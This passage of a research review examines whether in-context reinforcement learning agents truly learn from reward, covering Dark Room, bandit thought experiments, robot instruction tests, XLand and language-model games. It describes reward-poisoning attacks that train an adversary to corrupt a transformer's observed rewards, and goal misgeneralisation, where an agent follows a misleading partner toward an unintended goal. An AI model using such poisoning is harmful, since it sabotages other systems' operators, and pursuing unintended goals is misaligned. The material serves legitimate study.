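- It meets the literal definition of **reward-driven adaptation**, because the agent improves with fixed weights and goes somewhere else if the reward appears somewhere else. Yet it never estimates how good an action or a place is.
- Once a reward has appeared, the agent acts like a **goal-conditioned policy** whose goal is the rewarded cell. But nobody supplied that goal, and the agent had to find it.
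- It resembles **task identification** because a single reward settles which of the 81 tasks is running. But it works equally well for a cell that was never a goal in training, so it doesn't need a list of trained tasks.

After the first reward, an ideal agent in Dark Room would also follow the rule. Dark Room has one goal, which always gives a reward and doesn't move during a lifetime, so a single reward is enough to establish where it is. Good results on unseen goals therefore cannot show whether an agent is following the rule or using a more general method.

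The rule soon fails outside Dark Room. If one cell gives a reward 30% of the time and another 90% of the time, an agent following the rule returns to whichever rewarded it most recently, without comparing the two. If a door gives a reward only after the agent has picked up an unrewarded key, the agent goes straight to the door without the key and gets no reward.

### Why did expert distillation fail?

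Marks attributed the failure of expert distillation to its training data. Every recorded episode ended in success, so the model had no example of how to respond to failure. He guessed that it picks some goal position from training and keeps walking there, however often it goes unrewarded. The failure would otherwise seem to count against his view, because that model also had several episodes and their rewards in its context and might have been expected to learn the same shortcut.

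Laskin and colleagues attributed the failure to a lack of exploration, and Marks agreed with that description. But he thought that when the context contains no success, the exploration in algorithm distillation might only be imitation of an incompetent agent.

Two other results fit his explanation. The expert model kept performing at the level of the episodes at the start of its context, as it would if it copied earlier behaviour regardless of reward. The transformer in Zisman and colleagues improved on unseen goals even though its demonstrator had learned nothing. Neither result proves that the model in Laskin and colleagues used the shortcut.

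One commenter replied that the shortcut might explain the results while some real distillation was also taking place, and expected later work to try harder tasks. Another argued that Watermaze was a fairly large environment, where the agent sees only images and must find its way to a particular point. The shortcut would still apply there, but the agent would first have to recognise a place from the images, which is harder than reading off coordinates.

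Marks answered that a model of this kind can learn only from the last few episodes, because its context is short. That is enough when one successful episode shows how to play perfectly, but he considered it far too little for a large environment with random events, where the agent must combine evidence from many visits. He suspected that the tasks had been chosen because a model with a short context could solve them.

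A commenter also wondered why the transformer learned faster than the agents it was supposed to imitate. Part of the reason is that each source agent in the dark environments had a hundred parallel copies behind it. The transformer's speed is therefore only weak evidence for another possible explanation, that it learned to copy the last successful episode because this was easier than faithfully imitating slow progress.

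Marks said he would change his mind if a model trained on Dark Room could learn, from context alone, to collect keys and unlock boxes. He would take that as strong evidence of a reasonably general learning algorithm. Dark Key-to-Door doesn't meet this standard because the model tested on it had also trained on keys and doors.

Success on Marks's test would be strong evidence of learning, but failure would be ambiguous. Keys and boxes bring new observations and perhaps new actions, so a network with a good rule for learning from reward might still fail because it couldn't interpret those inputs. A milder version would keep the room, moves and observations of Dark Room and change only how the rewards work.

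### Differences that a test can detect

Suppose such a milder test compares three agents. The first considers only the goals it trained on, and the second follows Marks's rule. The third keeps an estimate for every cell, equal to (rewards + 1) / (visits + 2), and heads for the cell with the highest estimate.

| Situation | Trained goals only | Marks's rule | Estimate for each cell |
|---|---|---|---|
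| Goal in a cell that was never a training goal | No reliable return | Returns after one reward | Returns after one reward |
| One cell pays 30% of the time, another 90% | No suitable task on its list | Follows the latest reward | Usually settles on the 90% cell |
| No reward found so far | Searches the remaining trained goals | May search the same cells again | Prefers cells it has not visited |

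The situation in the last row occurs in ordinary Dark Room lifetimes, so researchers can check it without a new task. If an agent could search 16 new cells in every episode until it found the goal, its chance of finding it would be 20% in the first episode and, if it had still not found it, 25%, 33% and 48% in the next three. Real figures would be lower because distant cells take longer to reach. Under Marks's rule, the chance should stay flat or fall, since a random search finds the goals near the starting cell first. Marks allowed that the model might have learned to try a different part of the room after an unsuccessful episode, so a rising chance would count against only the simplest version of his rule.

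An experimenter can test whether task C is missing from the slot machine agent's list or is on it with a very low probability. The experimenter gives the agent a record of ten pulls of arm 3, all of which paid out, and sees which arm it pulls next. If the agent considers only A and B, the record is equally improbable under both and doesn't change their relative probabilities. If the agent gave C an initial probability of one in a million, C is now about 7,000 times as probable as A or B, and the agent should choose arm 3. If it doesn't, a lack of exploration can't be the reason, because the record already contains the pulls.

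An agent cannot reuse stored routes when the labels for places change. *From memories to maps* (2025) uses the method of Lee and colleagues to train transformers on grids where each location appears as a list of random numbers, and tests them on lists absent from training. To get back to a reward, the agent must know where it was and also work out from its record which labels belong to neighbouring places. In a second set of tasks, the layout changes as well. The training mazes are trees that branch at random, and the test maze is a tree in which every path keeps splitting in two.

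## What happens when the reward or the goal is changed while the agent is acting?

An experimenter can test how the slot-machine agent uses its rewards by giving it a made-up record, or by letting it play normally and changing one of its inputs partway through. If the rewards it observes stop matching the real payouts, an agent that relies on them should make worse choices, while an agent that follows a goal input should play as before.

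### The reward side-channel proposal

In 2019 Evan Hubinger proposed an experiment of this kind, which he called "reward side-channels". Researchers would train an agent by reinforcement learning and include the previous step's reward in its observations. At test time they would alter this observed reward and measure how much the agent pursued the original reward and how much it switched to the altered one. Hubinger suggested using a recurrent network or a transformer so that the agent could track rewards over several steps.

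He wanted to know whether trained agents hold their goals internally or read them from something in the environment. He predicted that an agent with a purely internal goal would either keep doing well on the original reward or do badly on both the original and altered rewards. An agent that reads its goal from the environment would do well on the altered reward and badly on the original one.

The proposal includes two comparison agents. One never receives the reward as an input and serves as a baseline. The other sees, before each step, the reward each available action will bring. On the slot machine, it might see 1, 0, 0 and pull the arm marked 1, and it would average about 92 payouts per hundred pulls this way. A quick response to changed rewards doesn't prove that an agent is learning, because this agent would respond on its first pull without any memory.

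Hubinger also suggested adding noise to the observed reward, passing it through a randomly initialised neural network, or making the agent work to see it. Suppose an agent trains with a scrambled signal that is −0.7 after a payout and 0.3 after a miss, while the training algorithm still uses the true reward. The agent can learn that −0.7 indicates a good arm. It then uses the signal as evidence about the arms and doesn't try to increase it.

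His predictions don't distinguish an agent that uses reward as evidence of which arm is good from one that simply seeks high numbers on its reward input. If the reward is altered to give false evidence, both agents would go to the wrong arm and do well on the altered reward. The test is most informative when the agent could also find its goal without the reward, for example by looking for a coin.

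### Predictions for the slot machine

The table gives predictions for three agents in task A, where arm 1 is the good one. The recogniser considers only tasks A and B. The reward learner estimates each arm's payout rate as (payouts + 1) / (pulls + 2), pulls the arm with the highest estimate and breaks ties at random. The goal-follower's goal input is the number 1. The first three changes last for the whole lifetime, and the other two happen after thirty pulls.

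| Change | Recogniser | Reward learner | Goal-follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rewards inverted | Settles on arm 2 | Settles on arm 2 or arm 3 | Stays on arm 1 |
| Observed rewards randomised | Wanders between arms 1 and 2 | Ends on any of the three, by chance | Stays on arm 1 |
| Observed rewards set to zero | Alternates between arms 1 and 2 | Pulls all three equally often | Stays on arm 1 |
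| Good arm moves from 1 to 2 | Moves to arm 2 after a delay | Moves to arm 2 after a delay, perhaps trying arm 3 first | Stays on arm 1 |
| Goal input changes from 1 to 2 | No change | No change | Moves to arm 2 |

Inversion swaps rewards and misses in what the agent observes. The arms then seem to give rewards at rates of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. The recogniser never pulls arm 3, so its record looks exactly like one from task B. The learner finds arms 2 and 3 equally good and settles on each in about half of its lifetimes.

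If an agent stays on arm 1, it isn't using its rewards. If it moves to arm 2, it is using them, but it could be a recogniser or a learner. Ending on arm 3 rules out a recogniser that considers only tasks A and B, but a recogniser that also considers task C would end there as often as the learner. Inversion therefore shows whether an agent uses its rewards, but it doesn't cleanly separate learning from recognition.

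The recogniser and the learner differ more clearly when the rewards are set to zero, though again only if task C is missing from the recogniser's list. The recogniser's misses on arms 1 and 2 keep cancelling each other out, so it never tries arm 3. The learner lowers its estimate of each arm it pulls, so it tries all three.

### When the good arm moves

Moving the good arm changes both the real and the observed payouts. The agent can't distinguish this from a change in the observed payouts alone, because it receives only the reward.

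How soon an agent reacts to the change depends on how much weight it gives to old evidence. After thirty pulls in task A, the recogniser's counter m is about 24. Once arm 2 becomes the good arm, each pull of arm 1 lowers m by 0.8 on average, so the recogniser takes about thirty more pulls to switch. The learner's estimate for arm 1 is about 0.88 at the change, and it also takes about thirty pulls to fall below 0.5, the starting estimate for an untried arm.

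Agents that discount old evidence react much faster. With the rule v ← v + 0.1(r − v), the estimate for arm 1 falls from 0.9 to below 0.5 in about seven pulls. A recogniser whose model includes a 5% chance per pull of a switch between tasks A and B reacts even faster. Two misses in a row make it switch to arm 2, even after a long run of payouts on arm 1. Quick recovery from a reversal therefore suggests that the agent trained on changing tasks, and may be a sign of recognition.

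Trained networks cope well with such changes. On two-armed bandits whose payout rates jumped during a lifetime, the network that Wang and colleagues trained in 2016 lost less reward than both Thompson sampling and a simple value learner with the best fixed learning rate.

In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and their co-authors (2018) simulated a reversal task that other researchers had given to monkeys. A target appears on the left or the right, and the monkey has to look at it. Only one side brings juice, and from time to time the two sides swap roles. After a monkey had experienced the swap on one side, its dopamine cells immediately responded differently to a target on the other side as well.

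The trained network reproduced this effect with fixed weights. Its activity fell into two clusters, one for when the left side was rewarded and one for when the right side was, and it switched between them after a single reversal. An agent with a separate estimate for each side would have had to try the second side before changing its estimate for that side. In this task, then, the network adapted to changed rewards by identifying which of two familiar situations it was in.

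*Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* supports a similar account of animal behaviour. The animals used where they obtained rewards as evidence about a hidden state that set the payout rates. In the paper's network model, one part infers the hidden state by learning to predict observations, and another learns which action suits each state. The researchers manipulated dopamine directly and concluded that it did not cause the animals' changes of belief. This is a reason to check every input that carries information about reward when testing artificial agents, because altering one may have little effect if the agent relies on another.

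In animals, the nearest equivalent of freezing the weights is blocking changes in the connections between nerve cells. *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* reports that mice needed these changes in the orbitofrontal cortex to get better at a reversal task over many sessions. Expert mice could still adapt from trial to trial within a session when these changes were blocked.

### False rewards in trained agents

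The 2018 paper also includes an experiment close to what Hubinger proposed a year later. Wang and colleagues gave a network the reward prediction error, which is the difference between the reward received and the reward expected, as an input in place of the reward. With its weights fixed, the network then chose between two levers whose payout rates shifted. When the researchers raised the signal after one lever had failed to pay, the network came to prefer that lever. When they lowered the signal after a lever had paid out, the network chose that lever less often.

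By Hubinger's criteria, this network pursued the altered reward. But the reward was the only clue to which lever was better, so the result doesn't show what the network would do if the reward conflicted with another cue it had learned to rely on.

In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025) tested how much damage false rewards can do to the decision-pretrained transformer of Lee and colleagues. They trained a second program, the attacker, to make the transformer lose as much real reward as possible. The attacker chose how much to shift the observed reward of each arm, with a penalty for large shifts, and the shifts affected 40% of pulls. Sasnauskas and colleagues point out that a policy without a reward input is immune to such an attack after training.

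Each machine had five arms with average payouts between 0 and 1. The table gives regret over 500 pulls, calculated from the real rewards, so lower numbers are better.

| Agent | True rewards | Random shifts | Attack designed for the transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 34.2 | 97.7 |
| Decision-pretrained transformer | 11.5 | 37.2 | 59.4 |
| The same transformer, trained against attackers | 13.0 | 38.7 | 24.8 |

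An agent that ignored its rewards would have a regret of about 167 on such machines. The transformer relied on its rewards, since false ones raised its regret fivefold, but even poisoned rewards were much better than none. It also withstood the attack better than Thompson sampling. That advantage disappeared on machines where a hidden rule linked the payouts of different arms. There, the attack raised the transformer's regret from 3.4 to 71.4, and that of a standard method designed for linked arms from 3.5 to 35.9.

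False rewards also reduced the return of an agent that had to move around. In a version of Dark Room with two goals, one worth 1 per step and the other worth 2, the transformer collected 306.8 per episode with true rewards and 143.5 under attack. An agent that went straight to the lesser goal and stayed there for the rest of the 200 steps would have collected more than 190.

Training against attackers makes the result of a reward intervention harder to interpret. The retrained transformer still had to use rewards to find the best arm on the five-armed machines, but it barely responded to the attack, so it could look like an agent with an internal goal. Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest that it samples from a posterior corrected for the possibility that some rewards are false.

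The three-armed machine shows how such a correction could work. Suppose training includes tasks A and B, each with both true and inverted rewards. Arm 3 appears to give a reward 10% of the time when the rewards are true and 90% of the time when they are inverted. A good recogniser would therefore pull arm 3 a few times to find out whether the rewards are inverted. If they seemed to be, it would choose whichever of arms 1 and 2 appeared to give rewards less often. An observer who saw it return to arm 1 despite repeated apparent misses might conclude that it ignored reward.

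The correction works only for the kinds of false reward seen in training. When the attacker could adjust its shifts during the game, the regret of a transformer trained against fixed shifts rose from about 23 to 88. A transformer trained against adjustable attackers kept its regret at 37, but it did worse than the others when the rewards were true.

### The misleading partner

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent whose rewards conflicted with another source of information. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) introduced this agent. It moves through a three-dimensional world with obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from episode to episode. It gets a reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a penalty for visiting a wrong one. During training, a partner that knew the order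 was sometimes present and could disappear partway through an episode. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner had gone.

In the test, Shah and colleagues replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway, kept collecting penalties and did far worse than a policy that moved at random. Its observations included the reward it had just received, so it had the information it needed to notice the problem, stop following and look for the right order itself. In the original paper's experiments, the agent even repeated a wrong route after the partner had left.

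*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* calls this unsurprising, since the agent had only met near-perfect experts in training. The slot machine illustrates how much reliability in training matters. Suppose each lifetime begins with a hint naming the good arm, and this time the hint is "arm 1". If hints were wrong in one training lifetime in a hundred, an ideal recogniser would give up on arm 1 after three misses in a row. If they were wrong in one in a million, it would give up after seven. If they were never wrong, it would keep choosing arm 1 however many times it missed.

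An agent that always follows the partner and ignores penalties would behave the same way, so the test doesn't distinguish the two explanations. It also doesn't show that the agent ignores reward in general, because the partner was absent from some of the training and the agent may well have used its rewards then. Inverting the rewards in an episode without a partner would help settle this.

The agent behaves much like a goal-conditioned policy, with its partner's movements in place of a goal input. It also acts competently, avoiding obstacles and keeping up with its partner. Shah and colleagues use the term *goal misgeneralisation* for cases like this, where an agent's abilities carry over to a new situation but it pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. They relay the developers' suggestion to train with more varied partners, so that following sometimes fails. The equivalent for the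 slot machine is to include some wrong hints.

### Changing a robot's instructions

According to the table, a goal-follower should move to arm 2 when its goal input changes to 2. Robots given written instructions often fail this test. A *vision-language-action model* is a network that produces movements from camera images and an instruction, which is its goal input. Researchers often test such models on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles objects such as bowls and groceries. They usually change the instruction before an attempt, not during it.

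In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed the instruction to ask robots for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to fetch the original object. When the researchers left the instruction blank, one of the models did about as well as before on a set of tasks with different objects, but much worse on tasks with many steps. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that a robot given random letters as its instruction made nearly the same movements as it did with the real instruction.

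In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) changed instructions and scenes in 381 attempts by a model called π0.5 and classified what the robot did. The robot carried out the original task in 52% of attempts and another task from its training in 15%. It did what the new situation required, at least approximately, in 27%. A few attempts mixed familiar tasks, and the robot's movements became incoherent in only 4%. This pattern is more complicated than the results above, which suggest that the models ignore their instructions.

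The switches to another trained task show that the instruction has an effect. They were common in a group of ten tasks that share one scene, where only the instruction specifies the task. Chen and colleagues compare the model's behavior to a lookup that finds the most similar training instruction and reproduces the movements paired with it. If that comparison is right, the model has a goal input but uses it to identify a trained task.

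In most of the other LIBERO tasks, the layout of the scene also reveals the task, so the model can do well in training without the instruction. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a model trained and run without any instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts on 24 household tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model that had them. High success rates on such tasks are therefore poor evidence that a robot follows its instructions.

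The robots in Chen and colleagues' study could still adjust their movements based on what they saw. In nine attempts, the researchers swapped the positions of objects and also shifted them by 10 centimetres. Each time, the robot corrected its reach for the shift but took the wrong object, the one that had taken the target's place.

Chen and colleagues also changed the goal during the action by altering the model's internal state. At every decision, they replaced the information that the movement part of the network reads with information from another task, while keeping the scene and the instruction the same. In 109 of 200 attempts, the arm ended up nearer to the other task's object, which never happened without the replacement. The robot stopped completing its original task, but it never completed the other one either, probably because the replacement also cut it off from current images.

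Their remedy, which resembles varying the partners, was to add demonstrations in which the same instruction called for different movements in different scenes, and to train on matching pairs together. When objects traded places, π0.5's average success rose from 36% to 59%. On a physical robot with objects in new positions, success rose from 3 in 40 attempts to 35 in 40, with the same number of demonstrations. The scenes had to look different enough for this to work. An early version used mirror images that were hard to tell apart, and success on ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

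### Changes that have other causes

A network may also react to an altered input because nothing like it appeared in training. When Shah and colleagues turned their agent's view of the world upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, and we can't infer its goal from that failure. Setting all rewards to zero on the slot machine carries a similar risk. In task A, ten misses in a row on alternating pulls of arms 1 and 2 have a probability of about 1 in 170,000, so a network will have encountered almost no such sequences in training and might respond in any way.

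As a precaution, researchers can record what the agent does as well as how often it fails, as Chen and colleagues did. They can also check whether the altered input causes failures by itself. When Fei and colleagues replaced all camera images with black ones, success fell almost to zero. When they blacked out only the room camera and kept the one on the robot's wrist, three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts. Since a black image alone didn't disable these models, their near-total failure with all cameras blacked out must be due at least partly to the missing information.

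For the slot machine, the safest alteration is to run task A but show the agent rewards drawn at the rates of task B, because every resulting record could have come from training. An agent that reads its rewards should then play as it does in task B. If it stays on arm 1, unfamiliar input can't explain why. However, this test doesn't separate recognisers from learners, since both move to arm 2. Separating them requires rewards that fit neither trained task, as on a held-out task, and these again risk confusing the network.

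Habitual exploration can look like a response to changed rewards. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) describes a transformer that plays three-armed bandits. In one version, training gave it no credit for rewards in later episodes, so it had no incentive to try an arm just to learn about it. It still chose fairly randomly at first and became more consistent as its record grew, with no appreciable loss of reward. If such an agent pulls arm 3 shortly after an experimenter inverts its rewards, it may just be choosing at random. Comparison with lifetimes in which the rewards were not altered would show how often it pulls arm 3 anyway. If the agent is responding to reward, it should also leave an arm more often after observing a miss than after observing a payout.

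The last difficulty is that other cues may reveal the task. *Been There, Done That* (2018) used machines in which one arm paid 90% of the time and the others paid 10%, much like tasks A, B and C. Each machine came with a picture, such as a barcode, and its payout rates were the same whenever that picture reappeared. The paper's agent could store what it had learned about a machine and retrieve it when the picture returned. It did much better than the 2016 network of Wang and colleagues, even when that network could also see the barcodes, because that network lost its hidden state between machines.

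When an agent can retrieve memories of earlier tasks, it can be unclear whether it is responding to its current rewards. Pairing a familiar barcode with new payout rates would test this, because the agent's memory would conflict with the rewards it now receives. An agent that relies on memory should start with the arm that used to be good, and the number of unrewarded pulls before it leaves that arm would measure how much current rewards influence its choices.

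## What does behaviour on unfamiliar tasks reveal?

A held-out task matches none of the training tasks, whereas a task with changed rewards may still match another one from training. An agent trained on tasks A and B that comes to prefer arm 3 in task C must have done more than choose between A and B.

Success on a new task reveals more the further that task is from the old ones. Task C has the same three arms and payout rates, so an agent would succeed if training had taught it that one arm is good and the others are bad. If an agent trained on slot machines learned to get through a maze, its success would be much harder to explain this way. But that agent would also be more likely to fail, perhaps for reasons unrelated to reward.

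### Four degrees of novelty

| What is new | Example | What success rules out | What could still explain success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | Dark Room with the goal in a cell that was never a goal in training | A list that holds only the trained goals | A list that covers every cell, or a shortcut such as returning to the last rewarded place |
| The reward rule, with familiar dynamics | Dark Room with one cell that pays 30% of the time and another that pays 90% | A rule that works only for the trained kind of reward | A longer list that includes other kinds of reward |
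| The labels of actions or observations | Dark Room with a "left" button that moves the agent up | A fixed link between each button or input and its meaning | A list of possible labellings, or a network designed to treat all labels alike |
| The task family | A slot machine, for an agent trained in Dark Room | Recognition of a trained task, and any rule tied to one family | Structure that the families share, a description of the goal, or knowledge from earlier training |

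The results on unseen cells in Dark Room and Dark Key-to-Door concern new goals, so they leave the most explanations open.

Changing the reward rule would distinguish two networks that *Automating AI Research* (Kirsch, 2025) compares on a small grid. The grid contains a heart worth 1 and a trap worth −1, both visible and in random cells. An ordinary recurrent network trained on this task went straight to the heart in every episode of its lifetime. The other network, SymLA, applies one shared learning rule to all its inputs, so it cannot store the fact that hearts are good in its weights. It began with returns near zero and learned from its rewards which object to collect. If the trap became the valuable object, SymLA should learn just as well, because for this network the swap only renames the two objects. The recurrent network would probably go on collecting hearts, because hearts were always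 worth 1 in training and it did not need to learn their value from its rewards.

Kirsch also tested new labels on three standard control problems. In one, CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right, and it observes four numbers, such as the pole's angle. Both networks trained with the numbers and actions in one fixed order and did about equally well in that order. When Kirsch changed the labels by shuffling the order, SymLA still did well and the recurrent network failed.

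CartPole has only 48 orders (24 for the input numbers times 2 for the actions), so an agent trained on all of them could pass this test by recognising the order. SymLA trained on only one, so it couldn't have passed that way. But its success follows from its design, since it can't tell one order from another and has to work out what its inputs mean in every lifetime. The test would be more informative for a network that could have relied on the order but learned not to.

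SymLA can also play slot machines with more arms than it trained on. After training on eight arms, it had a regret of 17 over 100 pulls on twelve-armed machines, the same as a version trained on twelve arms. Random pulling would have a regret of about 42. Training on two arms did not carry over to larger machines, apparently because two arms allow a more specialised solution.

Relabelling doesn't always produce a new task. Swapping the labels of arms 1 and 2 turns task A into task B, which the agent has already learned.

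### The shifted bandit

Laskin and colleagues tested algorithm distillation on ten-armed slot machines, with lifetimes of 100 pulls. The reward was more likely to be under the odd-numbered arms 95% of the time in training, and under the even-numbered arms 95% of the time in testing.

The learning histories came from upper confidence bound (UCB), a hand-designed method. UCB adds a bonus to each arm's average payout and pulls the arm with the highest total. In the standard version, the bonus is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the total number of pulls so far and n is the number of pulls of that arm, so arms with fewer pulls get a larger bonus. UCB treats odd and even-numbered arms the same way.

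Laskin and colleagues trained one transformer on these histories and compared it with expert distillation and RL². They scaled the scores so that pulling arms at random gets 0 and UCB gets 1. They published the scores only as a chart but described the outcome in words.

| Method | Mostly odd arms good, as in training | Mostly even arms good |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm distillation | Learns reliably | Nearly as good as UCB |
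| RL² | Learns reliably | Worse than algorithm distillation |
| Expert distillation | Better than random, but does not learn reliably | Poor |

Laskin and colleagues don't make it quite clear how badly RL² did on the shifted tasks. In their main text, they write that only algorithm distillation could learn these tasks, but in their caption they claim only that it generalised better. Replacing RL²'s recurrent network with a transformer generally didn't help.

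The result is weaker evidence against task identification than it looks, because even arms were sometimes good in training too. Suppose the 95% means that the best arm was odd-numbered in 95% of training lifetimes. Each of the five odd arms was then best in 19% of lifetimes, and each even arm in 1%. A Bayesian recogniser would start with these probabilities, which favour an odd arm over an even one by 19 to 1 but don't exclude even arms.

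Suppose the best arm pays 90% of the time and the others 10%, as in tasks A to C. One miss on an odd arm lowers its odds of being the best arm, relative to an untried even arm, from 19 to 1 to about 2 to 1. A second miss makes the even arm about four times as likely to be the best. Such a recogniser would therefore try the even arms only after seeing two more misses than payouts on each of the five odd arms, which takes 12 or 13 pulls on average. It would then soon find the best arm, and would collect about 75 payouts in 100 pulls overall.

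Standard UCB would do worse with the same payout rates, because it would spend only about half of its first 100 pulls on the best arm. An ideal recogniser could therefore beat UCB on the shifted machines, so a score close to UCB's is no evidence against recognition.

RL² trains for reward and should in theory approach this ideal. Its weaker result suggests that it learned to favour odd arms too strongly, perhaps because the lifetimes in which it gained from exploring even arms, only one in twenty, had little influence on its training. The transformer learned from the histories of UCB, which pulls every arm at least once, so it could learn to explore even arms from every training lifetime.

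In a stronger version of the test, an even-numbered arm would never be the best one in training. A recogniser limited to the training tasks would then fail, as it does in task C. *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning* describes a simple case with two arms, where the first is much better than the second in all training tasks. An ordinary recurrent network will learn to pull the first arm immediately, whatever rewards it observes. This is the best policy for its training tasks, but it fails completely if the second arm becomes the good one. The network may still be able to learn from reward, since the failure shows only that its training didn't require it to.

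### Gains within a lifetime

An agent can do well on a new task from the start without learning anything during the test. On grids where both objects are in new places, the recurrent network that goes straight for hearts scores higher in its first episode than SymLA, even though only SymLA adapts. The rise in score from the first episode to later ones is a better measure of adaptation than the first-episode score, because an increase usually means that the agent is using its record.

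The first episode can still be misleading if the agent sacrifices reward to explore. Suppose one agent earns 5 in every episode, while another earns 2 in the first episode while exploring and 5 in the second. The exploring agent improves by 3 points but ends up no better than the other.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by a team at DeepMind, gives its agent lifetimes of different lengths on the same task and compares scores from only the final episode of each. In a one-episode lifetime, the agent has no later episode to explore for. If it scores higher in the last episode of an eight-episode lifetime than in a one-episode lifetime, the earlier experience must have helped, unless the agent behaves differently merely because it can tell how many episodes have passed. Erasing its memory before the last episode would test that explanation.

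### New tasks in XLand

DeepMind's agent, AdA, acts in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world seen in first person. Each task consists of a landscape, objects, a goal and rules for what happens when certain objects meet. For example, a yellow sphere next to a black cube might turn into a purple cube. Some or all of the rules can be hidden, so the agent has to try combinations. It gets a reward only while its goal is satisfied.

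AdA receives a code for the goal as well as its previous reward, and so could combine goal-following with learning. It knows what it has to achieve but often not how. (What the team calls a trial is an episode in the terms used here, and what it calls an episode is a lifetime.)

The single-player version of AdA trained for 100 billion steps on a pool of 25 billion tasks, with one to six episodes per lifetime. The team then tested it with fixed weights on 1,000 new tasks from the same distribution, and scaled its scores by those of a copy fine-tuned on the test tasks. Given more episodes, AdA improved on over 80% of the tasks, with the largest gain from the first additional episode. A comparison agent trained only on one-episode lifetimes did as well as AdA when both had a single episode, so AdA's extra ability was in using further experience.

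These 1,000 tasks are new combinations of familiar elements. To go beyond these, the team wrote 30 tasks by hand and gave them to both AdA and human players. Median scores rose with more episodes for both, and AdA's rose at least as steeply on most tasks. Comparing absolute scores is less fair because the humans reported lag. AdA failed a few tasks that people could solve, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, which hardly ever comes up in XLand.

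In one handwritten task, *Wrong Pair Disappears*, AdA tried different pairs of objects in its first episodes and sometimes reached a dead end. After finding the right pair, it collected the objects more quickly in later episodes. By the eighth episode, it scored nearly as well as the copy that had trained on the test tasks. Repeating a solution it had found, as in the Dark Room shortcut, would explain part of this pattern, but AdA also refined the solution.

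A further experiment makes the shortcut less likely to be the full explanation. The team trained versions with up to 24 episodes per lifetime and gave some of them a longer memory. These versions kept improving for longer, especially those with the longer memory, so they were using experience from many episodes, not just the previous one.

XLand tests cannshow how much of AdA's improvement depends on reward. AdA observes what happens when two objects turn into a third, and it already has a description of its goal, so it could learn the hidden rules from observation alone. Running the same tasks without the reward input would show whether it does.

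According to *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023), a single training run of AdA takes five weeks, so most academic laboratories could not repeat the experiment. *XLand-MiniGrid* offers a library of much simpler grid worlds for this kind of research.

### New bodies

Kirsch's thesis also includes a 2023 study of general-purpose agents that learned on one simulated robot, the four-legged Ant, and then controlled others. The researchers first used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train Ant to walk, and recorded its attempts as it improved. A transformer then learned to predict the actions in these records, as in algorithm distillation. The records skipped some of PPO's progress so that the transformer would improve faster.

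Recordings of one robot wouldn't have been enough to train on. Even on an easier problem, in which Ant has to run forwards or backwards, a transformer trained on only one direction didn't learn the other. A transformer trained on both directions adapted to either, but in some test runs it misidentified the direction and kept running the wrong way. This agent seems to have been recognising which task it had been given.

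To prevent the transformer from memorising how Ant works, the researchers randomly mixed Ant's observations into 64 numbers and its motor commands into 16, using many different mixtures in training. Each of the 64 numbers could stand for a different combination of joint angles from one mixture to the next, so the transformer had to infer from the record how the robot responded. Because these sizes were fixed, the researchers could also connect the transformer to robots with different numbers of joints.

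They then tested the transformer on Reacher (an arm that must touch a target), HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner) and CartPole. Its average return rose within a lifetime on all three, although none of these robots had appeared in training. For comparison, they trained PPO from scratch on each robot. The transformer tended to improve with less experience than PPO, but it levelled off early and its final returns were much lower.

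The transformer can't have achieved this improvement by recognising a robot it was trained on. But it may have learned something simpler than a general method for reinforcement learning. For example, the usual rewards for Reacher and HalfCheetah include a penalty for large motor commands, so returns can rise somewhat if the robot uses smaller commands over time. A comparison run with scrambled rewards would show how much of the improvement comes from such simple changes.

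### New games for a language model

*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model that practises learning on some games becomes better at learning others. Its method, ORBIT, trains the model on lifetimes of three episodes. The hidden part of the game, such as the secret word, stays the same in all three, and the model can see its text record of earlier episodes. As in RL², the training reward covers the whole lifetime. In ORBIT, it is the number of episodes the model wins.

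The training games were rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and a version of Blackjack. The test games were Maze and Mastermind, with 256 examples of each. In Maze, the model sees only the four neighbouring cells and has nine moves to reach the goal. In Mastermind, it has three guesses to find a code of three different digits from 1 to 6, out of 120 possible codes. The feedback after each guess gives the number of digits in the right place and the number that are correct but in the wrong place.

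Lin and colleagues left out closer variants, such as Minesweeper on a larger board, because success rates on these quickly reach their ceiling, making adaptation hard to distinguish from memorisation. They compared ORBIT with the original eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and with a version trained on the same games but rewarded for one episode at a time. The numbers are success rates in the third episode.

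| Model | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22% | 27% |
| Trained on single episodes | 45% | 21% |
| ORBIT | 55% | 59% |

These are final levels, so they could partly reflect better play from the start. But ORBIT's success rate also rose with each episode in both games, while the model trained on single episodes soon levelled off or got worse. In Mastermind, all three episodes start with the same question, so a player who ignored earlier episodes would on average do equally well in each. ORBIT must therefore have been using its record of earlier episodes.

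The evidence from Maze is weaker, because training on single episodes already closed most of the gap there. It also accounted for most of the increase in exploration. After a failed first episode, the original model visited 1.64 new cells on average in the second, the model trained on single episodes 4.11, and ORBIT 4.69. (The three averages come from different sets of mazes, since each model failed on different ones.)

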